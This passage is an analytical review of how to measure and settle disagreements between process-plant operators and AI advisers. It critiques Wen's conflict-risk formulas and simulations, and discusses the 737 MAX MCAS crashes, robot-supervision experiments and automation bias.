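Wen bases the threshold for an observation conflict on the normal variation in the oil level. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far the level typically strays from its average, and the plant counts anything within $3\sigma$ of the average as normal. An observation conflict begins when the two readings differ by more than $\sigma$, a third of that margin.

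This is a strict limit. Wen assumes that during normal operation the difference between the readings also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A normally distributed quantity lies more than one standard deviation from its average about 32% of the time, so almost a third of comparisons in a healthy plant would count as conflicts. If software compared the readings once a minute and raised an alarm for each conflict, there would be about 230 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about three times the benchmark of 72. Wen acknowledges that the limit may be too strict, but sees an advantage in detecting conflicts before faults.

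A deeper difficulty is that $\sigma$ describes the movement of the oil. When the level rises by two points, both readings rise by two points and the difference stays the same. Healthy instruments disagree because of their own errors. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and each instrument has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the readings will differ by more than 2 points about once in 200 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 2 points, they will do so almost half the time. A useful limit would depend on the accuracy of the instruments, but this one does not.

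The limit for actions follows from the limit for observations. Let $g$ be the rule that turns a level reading into a valve opening, and let $g'$ be its slope at the setpoint, the number of points the valve moves for each point of level. Two actions conflict when they differ by more than $|g'|\sigma$. In the earlier case of the drifted transmitter, the adviser's rule moved the valve 5 points for a 10-point change in level, so $|g'|$ was 0.5. With a $\sigma$ of 2 points, the limit would be one point of valve opening.

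Wen adds two preconditions for an action conflict. The controller must have at least the same priority as the operator, because otherwise the operator takes over. The fault must also be confirmed, with both readings outside the $3\sigma$ range. An AI adviser that only recommends has lower priority than the operator, so under these rules it can never have an action conflict with them. Observation and interpretation conflicts therefore matter most for augmentation.

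### A worked example

Suppose the normal level is 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the AI's reading is 50% and the operator's gauge shows 57%, the gap is −7 points, or 3.5 standard deviations. This is an observation conflict because the gap exceeds the limit of one standard deviation.

Wen's sensor-fault study also gives the conflict a probability and a severity, and multiplies them to get a risk. For a vessel whose full range is much larger than $\sigma$, the probability comes to

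$$P = \frac{\Phi(-1) - \Phi(-|d_x|/\sigma)}{\Phi(-1)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. $\Phi(-1)$ is 0.1587 and $\Phi(-3.5)$ is 0.0002, so $P$ is 0.999. The severity comes from the inverse of a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With the two parameters that Wen chooses (1 and 10), it simplifies to

$$S = 1 - (1-P)^{1/10}$$

This gives a severity of 0.48 and a risk $R = P \times S$ of about 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1.

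The result does not depend on the units. Writing the gap as 0.07 and the standard deviation as 0.02 still gives a gap of 3.5 standard deviations.

The AI's reading is exactly normal, so no alarm sounds and the plant remains in the first of the six scenarios. The adviser recommends leaving the valve at 50%. An operator who trusts the gauge and applies the same rule would close it by 3.5 points, which exceeds the one-point limit for actions. But this does not count as an action conflict, even if a controller with equal priority moves the valve back, because only the operator's reading is outside the normal range of 44% to 56%. If the gauge is right, the operator has noticed a rising level that the automation has not detected, so the preconditions exclude the situation in which a human adds most.

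### The separator simulations

To simulate the conflict caused by a sensor fault, Wen ran the separator model for 3,000 seconds with a $\sigma$ of 0.01 m. The automation was a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the size of a deviation, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Wen modelled the operator as a simpler controller that moves the valve in proportion to the deviation. Wen then added three faults, one each for the second, fourth and sixth scenarios.

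In the first fault, the transmitter's reading began to rise at 500 seconds and triggered an alarm at 600, but the gauge was normal. Suspecting that sand from the crude oil had fouled the transmitter, the operator flushed it at 800 seconds. The reading was back to normal by 900, without anyone having moved the valve.

In the second case, both instruments showed the level falling, but by different amounts. From 1,300 seconds, the controller opened the valve while the operator tried to hold it back. The operator reset the transmitter at 1,600 seconds, and the level recovered by 1,700 seconds.

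The third fault ended in a spill. The transmitter's reading began to rise at 2,000 seconds, but the gauge showed the level falling. From 2,060 seconds the controller closed the valve and the operator opened it. At 2,500 seconds the valve broke and opened fully, and the vessel overflowed 20 seconds later. Wen calculated the risk at four moments:

| Time | Gap between the readings | Probability | Severity | Risk |
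|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 s | 0.02 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2,060 s (alarm) | 0.04 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,080 s | 0.05 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 s (valve breaks) | 0.30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simulation doesn't support Wen's conclusion that a conflict can become severe too quickly for the operator to respond effectively. The valve broke 440 seconds after the alarm, while the simulated operator had dealt with the first fault in only 200 seconds and the second in 300. The risk rose fast because the formula nears its maximum at a gap of a few centimetres, and the gap reached that size long before any oil spilt.

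The spill is weak evidence of how often conflicts break valves. Neither the level equation nor the formula for the valve's effect on the level includes wear, so the breakdown seems to be part of the script. The two formulas are also inconsistent. If the valve is held one point too far open, the oil settles at about 52% according to the level equation, but according to the other formula, taken at face value, it rises by 0.8 points a second and overflows within about a minute.

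Wen also tracks whether the gap is growing (the conflict diverges) or shrinking (it converges). During the first fault, the gap grew by about half a millimetre per second until the operator flushed the transmitter. Tracking this could help a control room, because a growing gap needs attention sooner than a steady one. But the gap also shrank to zero between 2,500 and 2,520 seconds, when the vessel was filling to the brim. Wen rightly says it would be meaningless to call this convergence.

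### Measuring a difference in interpretation

Gauge readings can be subtracted from each other, but diagnoses can't. Wen therefore represents each party's interpretation as a list of probabilities, one for each possible diagnosis, and measures the distance between the lists by their cross-entropy. Machine learning uses this quantity to score how badly a predicted set of probabilities fits the right answer. Wen's figures fit the form

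$$d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln q_i$$

where $n$ is the number of diagnoses, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the AI and the operator give to diagnosis $i$.

Cross-entropy is a poor measure of disagreement because it is zero only if both parties are certain of the same diagnosis. Suppose the operator and the AI both think a blocked outlet and a faulty transmitter are equally likely. They agree perfectly, yet the distance is 0.35. For total disagreement, the distance should be infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Wen gives 18.02 for two diagnoses, the result if software replaces the zero with $2^{-52}$, the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

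A second beta curve then turns the distance into a probability of conflict. With Wen's parameters (20 and 1), the probability is the twentieth root of the distance as a fraction of its maximum. The two parties who agreed perfectly would have an 82% probability of conflict. Wen avoids this case by assuming the operator always settles on one diagnosis, but that leaves out the operator's doubt, which is itself a conflict under the theory.

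In the simulation of interpretation conflict, Wen added errors to the separator in stages over 3,000 seconds:

| Period | Error added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 s | None | No conflict |
| 501–1,500 s | Small measurement errors, first by the sensor and then by the operator | Risk below 0.5, which Wen considers acceptable |
| 1,501–2,000 s | A sensor fault, and a ten-second misreading by the operator | Risk rises sharply |
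| 2,001–2,500 s | A logic error in the controller, on top of the sensor fault | Risk rises further |
| 2,501–3,000 s | The logic error and a misunderstanding by the operator, with the sensor repaired | Risk fluctuates |

Wen finds that an interpretation conflict produces readings much like those of an ordinary fault. An operator who sees the level swing cannot tell from that alone whether the transmitter or the controller's logic is broken. This is the simulation's most useful result, and it does not depend on the risk formula. The sensor was working again in the last period, so a check that only compared instruments could have missed the cause.

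The risk figures are harder to accept. At 2,001 seconds, the distance was 0.006% of its maximum. Taking the twentieth root of this gave a probability of 62%, and a separate formula gave a severity of 2.46, for a risk of 1.52. With the same settings, the severity at the maximum distance is only 2.69, so nearly any disagreement produces a severity close to the maximum.

Wen's simulation represented the logic error and the operator's misunderstanding by changing how strongly each controller responded to a deviation. It had no diagnoses in the usual sense, so it can represent an operator who overreacts but not one who suspects a different piece of equipment.

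### Faults and deliberate interference

Wen used a different process, a continuous stirred tank reactor, to study conflicts caused by a cyberattack. In this vessel, chemicals react while a stirrer mixes them and a coolant controls the temperature. Normally the reactor was at 373 K (100 °C) and the coolant was at 299 K, within a permitted range of 276 to 322 K. The controller used model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan adjustments within set limits. Each simulation lasted 1,000 seconds, and one of five forms of interference began at 200 seconds.

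The controller compensated for two of the five forms for a while, but could do little to counter the other three. Its partial success could mislead an operator. In one run, the concentration of the chemical in the reactor stayed normal until 430 seconds, and the operator and the automation had the same reading of it, although by then they had disagreed about the coolant for 230 seconds. The concentration later fell from 2 to 1.36 kmol per cubic metre and the reactor warmed to 384 K. A monitor that compared only the concentration readings would have found no conflict at any point.

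Wen also concludes that the difference between the two parties' actions equals the strength of the interference. This follows directly from the assumption that the simulated operator always does what the controller would have done without interference, so only the interference can make their actions differ. A real operator might misread the situation and add a further error.

An operator needs to know whether a conflict comes from a fault or an attack, because a repair such as cleaning a transmitter will not stop an intruder. Wen proposes treating a conflict as an attack once its probability reaches 0.5 or its risk reaches half the maximum. In the reactor, the probability passed its threshold at 257 seconds and the risk passed its threshold at 458 seconds. Wen considers the later time more reasonable.

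Neither rule can identify the cause, since a large fault also produces a large gap. In Wen's later simulation of the separator, an attack feeds the controller false readings and produces a risk of about 1.52. This is above 1.34, half the maximum, so Wen correctly classifies it as an attack. But the sensor fault in the interpretation study produced readings with the same distribution, and a risk of 1.52 at 2,001 seconds, so the rule would have classified that fault as an attack too.

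### What the risk number means

Safety engineers usually calculate risk from how often an accident happens and how much harm it does. Wen multiplies two numbers with similar names, but in the sensor-fault study both come from the gap between the readings. $P$ measures how unusual the gap is, not the chance of a conflict, because any gap of more than $\sigma$ is already a conflict by definition. The severity depends only on $P$, so it doesn't account for the vessel's contents or the people nearby. A gap of 3.5 standard deviations gets a risk of 0.48 whether the vessel holds water or chlorine, and whether it is overfilling or running dry.

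The scales also vary between the studies:

| Study | What severity depends on | Severity at the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault in the separator | Gap between readings, in standard deviations | 1 |
| Interference with the reactor | Square of the coolant's deviation from normal, in kelvin | 529 |
| Interpretation conflict in the separator | Distance between interpretations | About 2.7 |

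A risk of 1 is the worst possible result in the sensor-fault study but negligible in the reactor study. A plant could not use these figures to decide which of two conflicts to deal with first, or as inputs to a layer of protection analysis.

Wen's *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, which presents the method in general form, makes matters worse. It gives the probability as

$$P = \text{BETA.INV}(P, \alpha, \beta)$$

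where BETA.INV is the inverse beta curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its shape. The formula defines $P$ by itself. With either pair of parameters used for the separator, the only solutions are 0 and 1, whatever the gap. The $P$ in the brackets is probably a slip for the distance divided by its maximum, as in the thesis. Even then the answer depends almost entirely on the parameters. For a gap of 7 points out of a possible 100, the pair 20 and 1 gives a probability of 88%, and the pair 1 and 10 gives 0.7%. No plant data supports either pair.

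The general severity formula, $S = e^d - 1$, sets no unit for the distance $d$, so the severity depends on the unit chosen. In the worked example, a gap of 7 percentage points gives a severity of about 1,096 if $d = 7$ and about 0.07 if $d = 0.07$. The sensor-fault study avoids this problem by dividing the gap by the standard deviation. Anyone applying the theory should do the same.

### Limits and validation

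Wen describes the models as illustrative and calls for empirical studies in several industries. The models follow one variable at a time, while an operator considers levels, pressures, temperatures and the sound of a pump together. Some also replace curved relationships with straight lines. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen concedes that it is debatable whether process variables can represent what a person observes and thinks.

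The most serious weakness of these studies is how they treat the human. Human error is one of the theory's four causes of conflict, but the sensor-fault study leaves it out because it is hard to predict and quantify. The study of interpretation conflict models it as a fixed misreading and a change in a controller's settings. No simulated operator gets tired, loses trust in the automation after a false alarm or gives in to avoid an argument. The AI is just as simplified, since every separator simulation uses an ordinary controller in its place. None of the simulations includes an adviser that explains a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the operator.

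There seems to be no published trial of the conflict model with real operators. The later paper *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) covers strategies for resolving conflicts and again applies its model to a two-phase separator.

A fairly simple trial could have operators in a training simulator record their gauge reading, diagnosis and intended valve setting before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers could then check whether larger differences between the operators' answers and the AI's led to worse decisions or slower responses, and set the limits accordingly.

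The recording matters in a working plant too. The drifted transmitter's error was ten times Wen's limit for the separator, but without a gauge reading nobody could calculate the difference. A plant could avoid this by fitting the gauge with its own transmitter and having software compare the two readings continuously, with an alarm limit based on the instruments' known errors. This would detect the drift without measuring anything about the operator.

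## Who should prevail when operator and AI disagree

Software can detect a disagreement by comparing the gauge with the transmitter, but the plant still needs a rule for choosing the valve setting. A disagreement changes how much the operator and the AI can each be trusted, so following whichever is usually more accurate works less well than it might seem.

### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose an alarm on the separator has only two possible explanations: the oil is really rising, or the reading is false. The AI adviser picks the right one 95% of the time and the operator 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions they would do as follows:

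| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 |

The operator and the AI disagree in 140 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 95 of those, or about 68%. A plant that always followed the AI in a disagreement would be wrong in almost a third of these cases. The AI is 95% accurate overall, but an objection from a fairly reliable operator is evidence that its answer is wrong. When the two agree, only 5 of the 860 answers are wrong.

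Always following the AI would produce 50 mistakes, half as many as always following the operator. But the operator's opinion would then never change a decision, so there would be little point in asking for it. If the plant instead checked every disagreement, and each check found the right answer, only the five mistakes shared by the AI and the operator would remain. Checking 14% of the plant's decisions would therefore remove nine-tenths of the AI's mistakes.

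That result depends on the operator and the AI making errors independently. Suppose both rely on the same transmitter, and the operator is wrong in half the cases where the AI is wrong. If their overall accuracies stay the same, they share 25 mistakes and disagree only 100 times. The AI is right in 75 of those disagreements, which makes it look more trustworthy, but even checking every disagreement perfectly would leave 25 mistakes instead of five.

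Overall accuracy can also mislead when the fault is unusual. If the AI's training data contained nothing like it, the AI might be right 70% of the time and an experienced operator 85%. The AI would then be right in 29% of disagreements. A plant that deferred to the AI because it was more accurate on ordinary alarms would follow the wrong party in most of these disagreements.

### When one mistake costs more

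So far every mistake has counted the same, but an overflow is usually much worse than a needless shutdown. Suppose a needless shutdown causes 1 unit of harm and an overflow causes 20. The operator believes the vessel is about to overflow, and the AI disagrees. If real and false threats are equally common, the operator has a 32% chance of being right. The expected harm is 0.32 × 20 = 6.4 from carrying on and 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 from shutting down, so the plant should shut down even though the AI is probably right.

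If the AI gives the warning and the operator disagrees, the chance of an overflow is 68% and the case for shutting down is stronger still. In general, shutting down is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an overflow if the plant carries on, $c$ the cost of a needless shutdown and $L$ the cost of an overflow. With costs of 1 and 20, the threshold is 4.8%, and a warning from either party exceeds it.

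The answer changes if real threats are rare. Suppose only one event in 100 is real, and both parties are as accurate on real threats as on false ones. A warning that only the operator gives is then right about 0.5% of the time, and one that only the AI gives about 2% of the time. Both are below the 4.8% needed to justify a shutdown, so the plant should keep running. An overflow would have to cost about 209 times as much as a shutdown to justify stopping on the operator's warning alone, and 47 times as much to justify stopping on the AI's alone. A toxic release that could kill people might well exceed both figures, while a small spill into a drain might exceed neither.

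### The case for the operator

The most familiar rule gives the operator the final say. Wen recommends that once a sensor fault is confirmed, the operator should clearly have priority, the plant should be able to switch to manual control, and operators should have simple procedures for resolving the conflict. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen argues more generally that AI should not have higher priority than people because it cannot make value judgements. Texas A&M (2024) similarly argues that people take a wider view that includes ethical and social factors.

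Accountability is another reason the operator should prevail. An operator can explain a decision to an inquiry and take responsibility for it, but software can do neither in any useful sense. It would also be unfair to blame operators for decisions they had no power to change.

These arguments are better suited to disagreements about values, such as whether to risk a small spill to avoid cutting off a hospital's gas supply, than to disagreements about facts. The operator's values don't help to establish whether sand has fouled a transmitter, for example. Wen also concedes that an AI that must always give way cannot resist sabotage by a person.

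To exercise final authority, the operator must also know that there is a disagreement. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) tested what people do when their goal conflicts with the action of an automated robot. Thirteen French defence staff with experience of operating robots each sat in a closed room and supervised a real ground vehicle through a screen. The robot drove itself to a search area, and the participant then took over with a joystick to read messages on both sides of a target.

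While the participant was doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took back control and headed for base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". Participants had learned to let the robot return immediately in this situation, and had practised it once, but they could still override the robot for as long as they used the joystick.

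Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. They said the robot's behaviour had surprised them and they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. Eye-tracking data confirmed that none of the nine looked at the battery display. They spent 95% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82% for the four who let the robot go. Their heart rate averaged 17 beats per minute above resting level, compared with 3 for the other four.

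The counts show that people can overrule a correct automated action without knowing the reason for it. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that the conflict narrowed participants' attention. Dehais and colleagues grouped participants by what they did, so those who missed the warning may simply have been the ones already absorbed in the video. No group had a low battery without a conflict. One of the two groups had only four people, so the researchers rightly ran no statistical test on the difference.

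A change to the display made a large difference in a related experiment. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) reports on 23 people who faced the same scenario. Of the 12 who used the ordinary display, eight persisted with the target. For the other 11, the software removed the video for one second, showed an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three seconds, and then laid the explanation over the video for another three. All 11 noticed the low battery, and ten let the robot return. The last one carried on, believing that enough power remained.

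A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the new display had no effect. Participants had the same authority over the robot in both groups, but the explanation helped them use it well. A control room could do something similar by showing the reason for a disagreement where the operator is already looking, instead of adding another alarm elsewhere. The robot stood still during the explanation, but a separator keeps filling, so hiding the oil level even for a second would be harder to justify. The explanation in the experiment was also correct, whereas a wrong one from an AI adviser could distract the operator from a real problem.

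### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show how a person can have authority over an automated system and still lose control. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the aircraft. The crashes show how a disagreement over control can develop, but they are not evidence of how often AI is wrong, because MCAS was conventional automation that applied fixed rules to sensor readings.

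*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes MCAS as software that operated during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If either of the aircraft's two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor from all electric commands.

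On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS, an automated flight control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though not fully for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor error. The captain used the cutout switches, then turned the system back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser manually. Both crews could overrule MCAS, but only the earlier crew stopped it from acting again. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training covered MCAS.

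On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew apparently used the cutout switches. Switching to manual control stopped MCAS's commands, but MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight data showed two short electric commands to raise the nose, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

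According to the NTSB, pilots could counter each MCAS command and disconnect the motor, whereas Wen describes MCAS as having prevented the pilot from recovering the aircraft manually. The NTSB attributed the problem to Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the failure and respond correctly. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. Test pilots therefore did not face the vibrating control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault would cause. On all three flights, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

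The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* records that Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, listed as a probable cause MCAS's repeated commands in response to the faulty reading, and that the NTSB contested the report.

Plants that count the operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer assume that the operator will respond correctly. To test this assumption properly, a training simulator should reproduce all the alarms a fault would set off, not just the movement of one valve. Operators also need a way to stop the automation from repeating a command they have rejected, and enough time to undo what it has already done.

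Boeing's redesign of MCAS reduced the software's authority. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a faulty reading, and stays within a limit that pilots can override with the control column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but the software can respond by doing nothing. This works when the aircraft can fly safely without the software for a while. Doing nothing would be a poor default for a controller that has to keep adjusting a valve to stop a vessel overflowing.

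### When time is short

The opposing case is that a machine should sometimes prevail. Wen cites Inagaki (2003), who argues that an automated system can be safer than a person and considers how to rank their actions. This argument is most convincing when a person has too little time to understand the problem and respond.

In Wen's separator simulation, the operator had time to investigate before the valve broke, but the vessel then overflowed in 20 seconds, too quickly for the operator's final authority to help. An automatic shutdown that closed a separate inlet valve might have prevented the spill.

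A safety instrumented system can already override the operator under conditions that engineers set. It needs a reliable sensor, a condition that indicates danger, and an action that makes the plant safer. MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not meet these requirements, because it responded to a faulty sensor reading with a dangerous action.

A more flexible rule would shift authority according to the time left. If the level rises at a constant rate,

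$$t = \frac{h_{\text{limit}} - h}{r}$$

where $t$ is the time left, $h_{\text{limit}}$ the highest safe level, $h$ the current level and $r$ the rate of rise. Suppose the oil stands at 0.60 m and the limit is 0.80 m. At 0.02 m per minute the plant has ten minutes, and at 0.20 m per minute it has one. If checking the gauge and closing the inlet take four minutes together, the operator should decide in the first case and the automation in the second.

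This rule can fail when the operator and the AI disagree about the measurements themselves. A transmitter that drifts quickly would show the level rising quickly towards its limit and transfer authority to the automation, even though the oil had hardly moved. The time estimate therefore has to come from an instrument that neither the operator nor the AI is relying on in the disagreement.

Shifting authority according to Wen's conflict risk would be worse, because the risk value does not show whether the operator or the controller is right. In the simulation that ended in a spill, the risk reached 0.50 at the alarm. If the transmitter was at fault, as in the first two cases, shifting authority to the controller at that value would have let it act on a wrong reading. Shifting authority to the operator instead would fail whenever the operator had misread the gauge.

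Any rule that moves authority between operator and machine also has to make the change obvious. Nine people in the first robot experiment missed a flashing message that control had passed to the robot. In a control room where control passed between operator and machine several times an hour, there would be many chances for the same mistake.

### A third person or a safe state

Wen also suggests immediately referring a conflict to a person outside the human-AI system. Suppose this person is right 90% of the time, makes independent errors and settles all 140 disagreements in the earlier example. They would get 14 wrong. Adding the five mistakes shared by the operator and the AI gives 19 errors per 1,000 decisions, compared with 50 when the plant always follows the AI.

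The improvement comes from the third person's independent judgement, not from the casting vote itself. A supervisor who always sided with the AI would bring the total back to 50, and one who always sided with the operator would raise it to 100. Like the extra labellers of training data, the third person should judge before hearing either diagnosis, and preferably have a source of information the others lack. They must also be available at three in the morning and answer before the vessel overflows. A remote expert may know more about the fault but be unable to see the gauge or hear the pump.

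When nobody can settle the disagreement in time, the plant can go to a safe state. This avoids having to decide who is right, but it only works if the state is actually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and in a plant, shutting down one part can disrupt the next and restarting has risks too.

The rule would be expensive if the operator and AI disagreed often. If one event in 100 is a real threat, only one or two of the 140 disagreements in the earlier example would involve real threats, and about 139 shutdowns would be needless. Operators under pressure to maintain production might start agreeing with the AI to keep the plant running, and the plant would then lose the independent opinion that made disagreements useful.

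A shutdown is not always necessary. In the earlier case of the drifted transmitter, leaving the valve alone while someone checked the gauge would have kept the oil at the right level. The same pause would be dangerous if the outlet were blocked, because oil would keep flowing into the vessel. A plant can therefore pause first only if the pause has a time limit and the plant has an independent automatic shutdown.

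### Tolerating and resolving a conflict

Another option is to design a controller that keeps the plant stable while the operator and AI disagree. Wen calls this conflict-tolerant control and considers it the essence of conflict resolution. Wen suggests that existing fault-tolerant and predictive control methods might smooth out or offset a conflict's effects, but does not give a finished design in the thesis. Wen also expects any such controller to become ineffective once the fault or attack is strong enough.

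Tolerance can also hide the problem, as it did for a while in Wen's simulated reactor. An operator would want the extra time that tolerance provides, but only with a clear message that the controller was compensating more than usual. Without that message, the operator might see no sign of trouble until the controller could no longer compensate.

Wen does give mathematical conditions for when a conflict stops diverging and begins to converge. Let $D$ be the size of the gap between the two readings or actions. If $D$ exceeds the limit for a conflict, resolution begins at a time $t$ when

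$$D'(t) = 0, \qquad D'(t-\varepsilon) \geq 0, \qquad D'(t+\varepsilon) < 0$$

where $D'$ is the rate at which the gap changes and $\varepsilon$ is a short interval. In words, the gap was growing or steady and has just started to shrink. Wen's simulated operator reached this point twice, by flushing the transmitter and later by resetting it.

This only begins to resolve the disagreement, since the readings may still be far apart. Real readings also fluctuate, so Wen recommends smoothing them with a moving average before calculating the rate. But with a steady trend, an average over the last 60 seconds lags the actual value by about 30 seconds, which matters if the vessel can overflow in 20 seconds.

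More seriously, the conditions can be met even when the operator gives in to bad advice. If the AI recommends 45% and the operator accepts it, the gap between their actions falls to zero, whether or not 45% is right. In the case of the drifted transmitter, this would have counted as a resolution while the oil sank below its normal range. Wen's practical advice avoids this problem by focusing on the cause, which means restoring the power, correcting the wiring, and cleaning, recalibrating or replacing the sensor. But Wen doesn't say who should control the valve during the repair.

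Wen and Khan's 2024 model adapts the ways people resolve conflicts with one another to conflicts between people and AI. It calculates the risk of a conflict and sets out strategies to minimise that risk. Wen and Khan apply it to the control of a two-phase separator, and they expect the approach to help AI systems respond better to human input in real time.

Wen's thesis had already suggested five strategies from research on human conflict as possible inspiration: avoiding, competing, compromising, accommodating and collaborating. At the separator, competing would mean that one party imposes its setting, and accommodating would mean that one party gives way. Avoiding could mean leaving the valve alone for now, and collaborating would mean looking for the cause together.

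Compromise is a poor way to settle a disagreement over a valve setting, because splitting the difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis only makes the error smaller. With the drifted transmitter, halfway between the AI's 45% and the operator's 50% is 47.5%. By Wen's equation, the oil would settle at about 0.45 m, below the normal range of 0.47 to 0.53 m. The operator's setting would have kept the level exactly right.

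The aim of minimising conflict risk needs care. If the risk depends on the gap between the parties, as in Wen's earlier studies, the quickest way to reduce it is for one of them to give in. A useful test would compare strategies by how often the vessel overflows or runs dry, including cases where the AI is wrong and cases where the operator is. This could be done with a simulated separator, but testing whether people follow the chosen strategy under pressure would require real operators.

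### Combining the rules

At a real separator, the rules for settling a disagreement could change as time runs out. When the operator and the AI first disagree, the valve stays where it is and the operator compares the gauge with a second transmitter that the AI does not use. If this settles the question, the operator sets the valve. If it doesn't, a supervisor examines the readings without seeing the AI's diagnosis. Throughout, an independent system can close the inlet if the level reaches a fixed limit, and neither the operator nor the AI can disable it to keep the plant running.

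The operator can also shut the plant down early without the AI's agreement. This will sometimes be a mistake, but where an overflow could kill someone, the risk of a death outweighs the harm of unnecessary shutdowns. A warning from the AI alone would trigger the check, and would lead to a shutdown only if there was no time to check or the possible harm was severe enough.

No published trial seems to have compared these rules in a control room. Before adopting such a sequence, a plant would have to measure how long its operators take to notice a disagreement, read the gauge and reach the supervisor, including at night and during a flood of alarms. If those steps take five minutes and the vessel can overflow in three, the automatic shutdown has to come first.

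## How bias distorts the operator's judgement of AI advice

Rules for settling disagreements between the operator and the AI adviser depend on the operator objecting when the adviser is wrong and agreeing when it is right. If the operator accepts wrong advice without examining it, no disagreement arises, so nobody checks the gauge or calls the supervisor. An operator who dismisses advice out of habit may never find out that it was good.

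### Following the adviser too readily

Automation bias, the habit of following an automated system too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose the separator's transmitter has drifted and the adviser recommends closing the valve to 45%. An operator who does so while the gauge shows a normal level makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. Now suppose the transmitter is stuck at 0.50 m while the vessel fills. An operator who assumes all is well because the adviser gives no warning makes an omission error.

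This bias can have a large effect on decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and patients got unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This is a problem for industrial plants, where conditions are normal nearly all the time.

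Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines an operator as complacent if they monitor an automated system, check it less often than they should, and perform worse as a result. Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Many count omission errors as automation bias, but Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

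The difficult part of the definition is "less often than they should". Suppose a control room gets 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, the benchmark rate, and checking the adviser's diagnosis takes two minutes. Checking every diagnosis takes 144 minutes, a fifth of the shift. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the checks uncover three or four wrong diagnoses. Skipping some checks is sensible, but the operator can't know in advance which ones are safe to skip.

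Complacency also reduces the gains from a better adviser. In an invented example, an adviser is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions and the operator catches 60% of its mistakes, leaving 20 uncaught. An improved version is wrong only 20 times, but the operator has come to rely on it and catches just 10%, leaving 18. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to be complacent with highly reliable systems. It also cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without it.

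### Staying close to a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. An operator who would have left the valve at 50% sees a recommendation of 45% and settles on 48%. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial judgement, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final judgement. Here $w$ is (48 − 50) / (45 − 50), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. If the adviser was relying on the drifted transmitter, a valve opening of 48% would bring the oil down to about 0.46 m, just below its normal range.

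Giving weight to advice can make an operator's judgement more accurate. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error about 30% smaller than that of either estimate. Anchoring does harm when the operator has reason to doubt the advice but moves their estimate towards it anyway.

Confirmation bias leads people to give too much weight to evidence that supports what they already believe and too little to evidence against it. An operator who has decided that a surge is passing through the separator will notice the one reading that has stopped rising and explain away the others. The operator will then treat the AI adviser's agreement as proof and dismiss its disagreement as another software fault. The same operator can therefore accept wrong advice and reject good advice on the same shift, without generally trusting or distrusting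 AI.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake. An operator who remembers last month's false warning about the separator may dismiss a correct one today.

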